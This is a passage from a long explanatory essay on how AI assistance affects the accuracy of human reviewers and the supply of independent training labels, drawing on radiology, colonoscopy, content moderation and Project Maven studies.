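A hospital could stay above that level for years. If it had ten years of human-written reports and then let software write half of the new ones, software would have written one twelfth of the archive after two years and a quarter after ten, which matches the mildest mixture in the experiment. But if engineers trained only on the latest year, half of their data would be synthetic from the start, so Adam and colleagues' warning about this practice also applies here.

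How the text-only models wrote reports also sped up the loss of rare findings. They started from the word "Findings", with no patient to describe, and used a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes likely words more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose a finding depends on one choice between two words, and the model has correctly learned that it occurs in one report in 100. At that temperature, it would appear in about one report in 700. A second model trained on those reports and run at the same temperature would produce it in about one in 12,000. A hospital's software has a real patient's scan to describe, which should slow the loss, but in the experiment with real X-rays, images alone didn't prevent the collapse.

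With software such as ChestLink, radiologists would still write most of the reports on masses and fractures. The more likely problem is that text mining would label some missed abnormalities as normal.

### Human verification

He and colleagues say the decline occurs "in the absence of mandatory human verification" and call for rules that require physicians to check AI-written records. Their evidence on this is indirect. Two physicians, who did not know which generation had produced each text, edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. They changed about 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% from the next generation and 88% from the two after that.

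The researchers never trained a model on the corrected summaries, so they did not test whether verification stops the loop. It plausibly would if physicians corrected as thoroughly as they did in the experiment, because humans would then have written most of the text in the later generations. But a model that needs 57% of its text rewritten before the loop begins is much worse than any a hospital would likely keep using. Physicians would change less of a better model's text, and more of its mistakes might go uncorrected.

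He and colleagues warn that a physician who is short of time could miss errors in fluent, confident text. The X-ray model makes this more likely because it omitted findings far more often than it invented them. A physician reading the report can question an invented fracture, but has to look at the X-ray to notice an omitted one.

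## What happens to the skill and attention of the remaining reviewers

Physicians who correct AI-written reports, radiologists who read the scans that software passes on, and auditors who check unflagged posts must notice when the software is wrong. Working with the software may make them worse at this. They may accept wrong suggestions, get out of practice, or change their standards because the software has changed how often they see a positive case. Researchers have studied all three, mostly in doctors and much less in content moderators.

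### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

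| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly.

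The gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. Having the radiologists rate the same mammograms without suggestions would have separated the benefit of correct suggestions from the harm of wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, probably more than a hospital would tolerate, and it isn't obvious which way this affects the result. Frequent errors may have made some radiologists more cautious, and people who had seen months of nearly perfect suggestions might check them less.

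Even a strong bias could be hard to see in a reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers working alone would get 40 of those 50 right. If they followed wrong suggestions as often as the inexperienced radiologists did, they would get 10 right. Their accuracy across all 1,000 cases would fall by just three percentage points. But the 30 lost corrections are the labels engineers most need for the next model, because they show where the current one fails.

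Radiologists may follow a wrong AI suggestion partly because they look less carefully at the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram showed no cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Telling reviewers to trust their own judgment would not help much if they had barely looked at the image. The result also makes it more plausible that the normal tag in PRAIM, the German screening study, caused radiologists to miss some cancers.

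Experts may be better at resisting false alarms from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, in 20 brain scans. Each reader judged every scan with and without AI, whereas the mammography experiment had no unaided readings. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

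The study had only 30 readings in each group, too few to establish that experts are immune. Its results may differ from the mammography results because a false mark directs an expert to something they can examine and dismiss, such as a normal variation in an artery, while a false all-clear gives them nothing to examine.

Dratsch suggests countermeasures in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. Software could show how likely each output is to be correct, hospitals could teach radiologists how the system reaches its outputs, and radiologists could be made to feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment didn't test any of these.

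Accountability could discourage doctors from using their own judgment. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a doctor who overrules AI and is wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel safer. A hospital would therefore need to question doctors who wrongly agree with AI as closely as those who wrongly overrule it.

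Asking reviewers how confident they are may not help either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists explained why they changed their answers after seeing AI output. They gave mixed reasons for changing a rating, sometimes saying that the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. An engineer who gives extra weight to labels from confident reviewers could therefore be giving extra weight to the model's output.

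Having reviewers record their judgment before they see the model's output, as in *WhoSaidIt*, takes more time but is a more reliable remedy, because they don't have to resist the output's influence.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Automation bias affects the decisions people make when they can see the model's answer, but deskilling would also affect the decisions they make without it, including independent labels and random audits. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel to find and remove growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

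*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software for spotting growths. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software switched on automatically on some days and was off on others. The study compared colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

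| | Before AI | After AI, software off | After AI, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes in the same months could have caused the fall.

The patients seen before and after AI was introduced may have differed. Michigan Public (2025) reports an outside researcher's objection that the patients' average age might explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common after 60. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. The odds of finding an adenoma were 30% lower after AI was introduced, and 31% lower once Budzyń and colleagues adjusted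 for sex and for whether a patient was 60 or older. Age and sex therefore explain little of the fall, although adjusting for age with only two groups is crude. The researchers also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find less. But Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than these figures suggest. The suspension also strengthens the objection about patients, because people from the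 waiting list may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to test whether they were rushing.

Deskilling alone does not easily explain the results with the software on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors had a lower rate with AI than they previously had without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Either their own performance had declined by more than the software could make up for, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the control groups of earlier trials may also have been deskilled, which would have made AI look more useful than it was.

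The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a drop that could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas, which matter most for preventing cancer, were found in almost the same number per colonoscopy as before.

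Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal that published the study. They call the change "skill reallocation". When software reliably marks growths, doctors may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the software off.

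The Polish data can't test this idea, because the researchers didn't measure most of the things doctors might have been doing better. For anyone who relies on unaided decisions as a check, changed habits cause the same immediate problem as lost skill, though habits should be easier to reverse. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said trials would have to establish whether the effect was real.

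### Later studies of colonoscopy

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue.

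| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced doctors' final rate looks higher than their first, but the difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the later patients being older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease.

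The study was large enough to show that a lasting loss as big as the Polish one is unlikely. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, but the Polish study's own interval reached 0.89, and the two studies counted different growths.

Both results may also be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI, but less so for one that uses it every day and relies on occasional unaided readings to check it.

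Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. On average, their final colonoscopies in the study came about 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage usually improve. Some of them also contributed very few colonoscopies to the last phase, in one case only 14.

A Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish design, because its doctors kept working both with and without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, calls this robust evidence against deskilling, but notes that the study took place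 at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. The editorial also wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced doctors, when every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

The detection rate may also miss another harm. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without AI as with it, and also more large adenomas. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The researchers had matched patients on recorded characteristics but hadn't randomly assigned them, so the patients examined without AI may have been sicker. If the letter is right, however, a programme could report a rising detection rate while its doctors missed more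 of the dangerous growths.

Colonoscopy is related to radiology, but the tasks differ in ways that affect how far these results apply to radiologists. An endoscopist has to steer the camera and can miss a growth by never bringing it into view, while a radiologist examines a fixed image that a colleague can read again later. The colonoscopy studies also tested software that marks suspicious spots for a doctor who still examines every patient. They didn't test what happens to people who no longer see the cases decided by software.

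The concern about control groups applies directly to one screening trial, MASAI, in which the same radiologists alternated between reading with and without AI. Deskilling could have lowered detection in the control group and exaggerated the benefit of AI. The control group's detection rate was about normal for such programmes, so there is little sign that this happened.

### When positives become common or rare

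Software can also influence reviewers without showing them any output, by changing how many of their cases are positive. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported that people searching images for a target are more likely to miss it when it is rare. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues found the same effect in radiologists, who missed more cancers when these were mixed into ordinary screening work than when they made up half of a test set. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and may want stronger evidence before they report something.

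*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) measured how large the change can be. The study used mammograms from 758 women screened at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. The researchers knew which women the original radiologists had recalled when they read these mammograms among thousands of normal ones. Other radiologists then read the 758 as a single list, without being told how many of the women had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed it if either had flagged it. Six weeks later, the radiologists read the list again with a commercial AI program.

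| | Original screening | Study list without AI | Study list with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women recalled (of 379) | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |

In the list where half the women had cancer, the radiologists recalled 75 more women with cancer and 118 more healthy women. They had become more willing to recall women, which doesn't mean they had become better at telling who had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that the list contained many cancers and lowered their threshold for recall without noticing.

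The study radiologists also couldn't see earlier mammograms or patients' histories, which would have helped them dismiss harmless findings, and they knew that no woman would be called back because of their decisions. These conditions probably caused some of the false alarms, so the figures show the combined effect of a high-prevalence list and an artificial setting.

The AI program then moved the radiologists' results partway back towards the original ones. The program's score ran from 0 to 100, and the researchers used a cut-off from an earlier study that matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Across the two readings of each mammogram, the radiologists changed 168 assessments from positive to negative after seeing the AI's output and only six from negative to positive. About two thirds of the changes to negative were correct, but the other 57 were for women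 with cancer. After discussion between the readers, AI led them to miss 39 cancers that they had detected without it and to detect 16 that they had missed without it. It most easily led them to dismiss subtle signs, such as a distortion in the tissue.

This affects the two kinds of human review in opposite ways. In the 100,000-case example, routing raises the share of positives in the main queue from 1% to 18%. Reviewers who expect to find violations should miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms. In an audit of unread cases, only one case in 950 is positive, so the people looking for what the software missed are doing the kind of search that people do worst. If they missed a third of the positives, an audit of 10,000 cases after the new kind of violation appeared would find about 21 instead of 32.

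AI screening has a similar divide. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer hundreds of times less often in scans the AI scored low than in those it gave the highest score. They knew the scores, so low expectations and automation bias would both have made them more likely to miss a cancer in a low-scoring scan.

The effect also makes it harder to correct an audit for human error, because the operator has to measure its auditors' errors at roughly the prevalence at which they work. A test set that is half violations provides plenty of examples of each kind, but the Karolinska results suggest that people behave differently on such a set. With the 33% false positive rate from the study list, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a negative prevalence for any audit in which people marked fewer than a third of cases as positive.

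An operator could mix a few known violations into an audit without telling the auditors which they were. The share the auditors caught would directly measure their sensitivity. If there were too many, though, the auditors would start to expect them, and the measurement would no longer apply to ordinary audits.

### Categories that widen as clear cases disappear

When positive cases become rare, people can also start to call more things positive. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues published experiments in which participants judged a long series of coloured dots as blue or purple. As the researchers showed fewer blue dots, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they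 began to reject harmless ones.

If moderators do this too, routing could cause label drift. Suppose software removes nearly all the blatant hate speech before anyone reads it. Auditors who see only what remains might gradually start labeling rude but permitted posts as violations. Measured prevalence would then fall more slowly than true prevalence, or even rise, and a model trained on the labels would enforce a stricter rule than the written one. This is an inference from laboratory experiments, but a slight increase in auditors' strictness would be enough to make missed violations appear to triple.

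Levari's result predicts more positive labels when positives are rare, while the findings on rare targets predict fewer, but the tasks were different. A tumour or a weapon in a suitcase is hard to find but fairly clear once seen. Levari's dots were in plain view, and the only difficulty was deciding how to classify them. Short posts are more like the dots, so auditors of hate speech may be more likely to widen the category than to overlook an insult. A long video presents both problems, because a moderator must find the relevant seconds and then decide whether they break a rule. Feedback may matter too, and people who audit unflagged posts rarely learn whether they were right.

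If an operator had reviewers relabel old cases to check for this, it would have to mix those cases into their ordinary work, because reviewers who received them separately would see a different proportion of violations and might judge differently.

### Google's video moderators

*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested model assistance on Google staff who moderate videos as their regular job. They have to mark which part of a video breaks which of hundreds of detailed rules, and they don't have time to watch every long video in full. The first version of the tool graphed a model's scores for seven kinds of violation along the video's timeline. The second covered 18 kinds and also marked suspicious segments, letting reviewers accept or reject each suggestion.

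Two ordinary reviewers and a more experienced one judged each video, and the researchers treated the experienced reviewer's decision as correct. The table shows how much better the ordinary reviewers did on videos sampled from live traffic. Precision here is the share of their violation decisions that were correct.

| | Precision | Sensitivity | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph compared with no assistance | +9.8% | +1.4% | 3,456 |
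| Graph and marked segments compared with graph alone | +10.0% | +5.6% | 2,914 |

Multiplying the two steps gives a total gain of about 21% in precision and 7% in sensitivity. Like Meta's figures for its language models, these are relative gains, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates.

The graph also cut review time by 14% for violating videos longer than ten minutes, and by 20% for those longer than half an hour. The marked segments then added 3% to review time, but reviewers submitted 24% more labelled segments per video. Automation therefore increased the supply of human labels in this case, because the model marked where to look and people still made the decisions. Over three months, the number of positive labels rose by 12 to 13% in three policy areas, and models trained on the larger supply scored 5 to 9% better on a standard measure of accuracy. The researchers tested those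 models on labels people had produced without seeing the marked segments, which avoids the inflated scores that Schroeder and colleagues found when GPT-4's suggestions had influenced the test labels.

It is less clear that the reviewers' measured improvement avoids this problem. Deodhar and colleagues argue that it does, because the experienced reviewers watched videos comprehensively and looked "beyond ML-hints". That wording suggests the experienced reviewers could see the hints too. If so, the hints may have pushed both groups towards the same answers, which would account for some of the apparent gain.

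The researchers say they saw little evidence of automation bias. Reviewers accepted 35% of the suggested segments, close to the 40% that the model was set to get right, so they were not approving everything. But the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they accepted the right ones. If 40 of 100 suggestions were correct, a reviewer who accepted 35 could have accepted 35 correct ones, or 25 correct and 10 wrong.

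Deodhar and colleagues also report that 56% of the segments reviewers submitted didn't overlap with a suggestion. Reviewers were therefore still searching for themselves, but they may have searched less thoroughly than before. For every 100 segments they submitted with only the graph, they submitted 124 with the suggestions, of which about 69 were their own finds. The drop from 100 to 69 may be harmless, because some of the original 100 would have been in places that the model now marks. To find out, the researchers would have had to count the violations that reviewers missed outside the suggested segments, with and without the tool.

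The study doesn't report how well the reviewers worked after the hints were taken away, so it provides no evidence on deskilling. There is very little published evidence on moderators' accuracy over time. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) knew of only two studies that had directly measured even how often moderators disagree with one another. Both had Reddit moderators judge past comments. Two moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in one study and 13% of 134 in the other. The new judgments differed from what had actually happened to the comments 28% and 26% of the time, respectively.

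Some of those differences may concern comments that no moderator had read when they first appeared. Reasonable people can also differ on how to apply some rules, so disagreement isn't always error. But disagreement limits what a platform could learn by having its reviewers relabel old posts after a few years of working with AI. If a quarter of the new labels differed from the old ones, that could be the ordinary level of disagreement. To attribute any of it to the AI, the platform would need to have measured how often its reviewers disagreed before they started using AI.

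## Labels and human review in Project Maven

Even less is known about how accurately military analysts judge images after years of working with software. The best-documented case is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense founded in 2017 to find objects such as vehicles and buildings automatically, at first in drone video. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years. Most public knowledge of it therefore comes from officials' speeches, contract notices and interviews.

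The name "Maven" now covers two connected systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, produces computer vision models that detect objects. Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, displays those detections on a map alongside other intelligence. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, users can check a detection, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike.

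### Who drew the first labels

By December 2017, people had individually labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven's first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January, according to Allen (2017). The team needed so many because the same object looks different when the altitude, angle or resolution changes.

Google, an early contractor, outsourced some of the labeling. The Intercept (2019) found from leaked emails that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images to a company later called Figure Eight, whose online workers marked buildings, trees and other objects. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed that these workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Websites offering this kind of work paid as little as $1 an hour.

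Workers who don't know what their labels are for can still outline a building accurately, but they can't warn engineers that the instructions ignore an important difference, such as whether a pickup truck has a gun mounted on it. These first labels were at least not influenced by suggestions from a Maven model, since none was in use yet.

Maven also started in a different position from content moderation and radiology. In 2017, a team of analysts working around the clock could study only a fraction of one drone's data, and nobody looked at most of what the drones recorded. When software scans this video without human review, it often does work that no person would have done, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the supply of human labels.

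### A labelling contract worth up to $708 million

NGA took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. In August 2024 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, called labelling "an additional tax" on analysts' time (Defense Writers Group, 2024). Analysts already file "structured observations", which are searchable records of what they see in an image. To label an object, they have to mark it again in a form a model can learn from.

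Whitworth was sceptical that models would soon train themselves. He expected adversaries to try to confuse the training data, and he trusted analysts with decades of experience to notice this and correct the models.

NGA decided to buy much more labelling. In September 2024 it invited bids for a contract called Sequoia, which it described as its largest labelling effort to date (NGA, 2024). A year later it chose Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup. The contract is worth up to $708.3 million (NGA, *Contract Announcements*) and runs for three years, with an option for four more (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025).

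Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort* (2024) compares this with the estimated $800 million spent on labelling worldwide two years earlier. That $800 million was for one year, whereas Sequoia's ceiling, spread evenly over seven years, is about $101 million a year, or an eighth as much. NGA may also spend less than the ceiling, and the contract covers language processing and business process automation as well as images.

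NGA has not said publicly how many labels it will receive or how they will be made. It posted the full request for bids on a classified website. Contractors might produce independent labels, or they might correct a model's suggestions on images that the model selected, and readers can't tell which from the price.

### Whether analysts' clicks train the models

The Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around a possible target and lets the user confirm or correct the software's label. One officer described agreeing with its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the system stored each click with its image, the military would get a large supply of labels at almost no extra cost.

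They would be assisted labels, subject to automation bias. Like the decisions in a moderation queue, they would show the model's false alarms but not the vehicles it missed.

Published accounts don't establish whether these clicks become training data. Whitworth's complaint suggests that in 2024, analysts' ordinary records did not automatically serve as labels the way radiologists' reports often do. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among its objectives better conversion of structured observations into labels and "increasing analyst feedback to models". The word "increasing" implies that the models already receive some feedback, but the page doesn't specify whether it includes accept and reject clicks. The agency is also exploring synthetic labelling.

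Some feedback reaches developers in other ways. Peter Kant, the head of Enabled Intelligence, told Axios (*Neurodivergent workers' AI edge*, 2024) that people first check satellite images with and without Russian fighter jets, then check whether the trained model identifies the jets correctly. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it. Developers can use such reports to fix a pattern that soldiers have spotted, but the reports don't provide a label for each image the software got wrong.

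### Object labels and targeting decisions

An object label records what something is, such as a truck or a tank, but a targeting decision concerns whether armed forces may lawfully attack it and whether they should do so now. In the exercises that Probasco studied, soldiers found, identified and located possible targets, ruled out those they could not lawfully attack, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units. Computer vision mainly helps with the early steps.

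In Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024), Whitworth defines labelling as a person identifying an object for the model, and he connects this to the task he stresses forces must perform, distinguishing combatants from civilians. An accurate object label can help with that task, for example when only one side uses a certain type of tank, but often it isn't enough. The label "truck" is accurate whether the truck carries shells or flour, and an attack that is lawful while the road is empty may be unlawful when a bus pulls up behind the truck.

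Allen made a similar distinction in 2017. He wrote that little is at stake when software counts the cars in a drone video, but that the same video can help decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may be attacked.

An object label can be correct and still be a poor guide to what to attack. In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images and asked soldiers to confirm it, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank was a good practice target, but in a war, firing at a derelict tank would waste a rocket. Labelers need a rule for whether a wreck counts as a tank, and a change in that rule would be label drift.

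Treating every rejected target as a false detection could damage a later model. Suppose users reject 100 suggested targets, 60 because the software mistook something else for a tank and 40 because a real tank was too close to houses. If the system recorded only "rejected", and engineers treated all 100 as false detections, 40 real tanks would be mislabeled in the training data. The next model might learn to overlook tanks near houses. No published account reports that this has happened, and the software could prevent it by asking users why they rejected each target.

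A second analyst can usually check an object label by looking at the same image. Checking a targeting decision is harder because it may have depended on intercepted messages or beliefs about who was inside a building, and sometimes nobody learns whether it was correct.

Better object detection can still protect civilians. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, describes a drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but when the team later tested Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. One Maven team member blamed delays to the project for the deaths of ten civilians in a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Software might have helped if the people responsible had failed to see someone, but probably not if they had seen everyone and misjudged who they were.

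### Accuracy in tests and in unfamiliar places

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. These figures are now old and do not include false alarm rates for either.

The practical meaning of these percentages depends on how people use the software. This example assumes that the percentages are shares of real vehicles found, and that people and software make unrelated mistakes. Of 100 vehicles, analysts searching alone would find 84. If they looked only at Maven's 60 correct detections and recognised 84% of them, they would find about 50. If they accepted all 60 and also searched for the other 40, they would find about 94. The last approach is the best, but it requires people to search every image, and the military adopted Maven because it had too many images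 for analysts to do that.

NGA now says that Maven's models have improved enough to "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The claim may be true for some objects in good conditions, but the agency's page doesn't specify the objects or conditions and gives no figures.

The models' accuracy depends heavily on conditions. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Probasco found that soldiers sometimes switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. This is sensible, but it requires soldiers to recognize the software's errors without its help.

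A large archive of labels from one war is therefore a poor substitute for labels from the next. According to the review, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the military narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. At that rate, training two dozen from scratch for a new region would take around 240,000 images, more than Maven's entire first training set. Sometimes the images don't exist. When the team wanted to build an algorithm to hunt submarines, it discovered that the navy's patrol planes wiped their hard drives after each mission.

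False detections create a different burden. Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, in an area of 100 square kilometres with 50 real vehicles, a model that found all 50 would also make 1,000 mistakes, so fewer than one detection in 20 would be right. Reviewers can't safely accept most of what such a model shows them. The review doesn't say whether the system hid low-scoring detections from users, which would make quick acceptance more reasonable.

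### Twenty people in place of two thousand

According to Probasco's study, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon and matched the performance of a targeting team from the US invasion of Iraq. The corps did this with about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 on the Iraq team, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

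The 99% reduction is in staff, and it doesn't show how many human judgments Maven eliminated. Probasco doesn't break down what the 2,000 people did, and some of them presumably moved information between systems, which produces no labels. The comparison is also between exercises and a real war fought about two decades earlier with older technology. It measures efficiency, and the study gives no error rate for either team.

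Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If 20 people shared that work and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision, the same pace as a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour. But a radiologist only has to judge whether an image looks suspicious. Many dismissals might take a few seconds, which would leave more time for hard cases. Whitworth said the time from detecting a target to attacking it had fallen from hours to minutes in one exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025).

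### Intelligence reports without human hands

In June 2025, Whitworth announced that NGA was circulating intelligence products that no person had worked on. Each carries the notice "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the notice also shows whether software analysed the image or only distributed the result, and software fills in these details.

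When software both analyses an image and sends out the report, NGA gets no human label for that image unless someone reviews it later. The number of reports produced this way is not public. Whitworth still wanted people to double-check models in work such as targeting, and said experienced analysts would be needed as "coaches and mentors" to refine the models.

NGA introduced the notice so that commanders and the president would know how an intelligence product was made. Engineers could also use it to keep machine-made reports out of later training sets, as hospitals could with software-written X-ray reports, but NGA hasn't said whether its engineers do.

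### Maven's use in 2026

The United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. In Ukraine in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps never passed along more than 267 targets in a single day. Kraus also mentions reports that Maven's software supported the capture of Venezuela's president.

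Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures appear to measure capacity, and they don't mean that US forces have attacked 5,000 targets in a day.

The number of users has also grown, though estimates are rough. CSIS estimates that there are now about 80,000, based on reports of more than 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. MeriTalk also gives the figure of more than 20,000, but for people using Maven through more than 35 software tools, so it may include users of tools other than Maven Smart System.

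On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a "program of record", which gives it a formal place in the defence budget. The department has requested $2.3 billion for it and a related system for the 2027 financial year. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven Smart System entirely to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. If NGA continues to build the detection models, clicks recorded in that office's software will have to reach NGA's engineers before they can be used to improve the models.

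Accounts conflict on how the system's speed has affected human review. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, while Manson says that people are losing the ability to cross-check its output. CSIS relied partly on Palantir's own documents, and Manson on interviews. Neither cites a measurement of how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

### The supply of independent labels

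No public source shows that Maven has reduced the number of independent human labels. The concern that it will is an inference from how such systems work and from the civilian cases.

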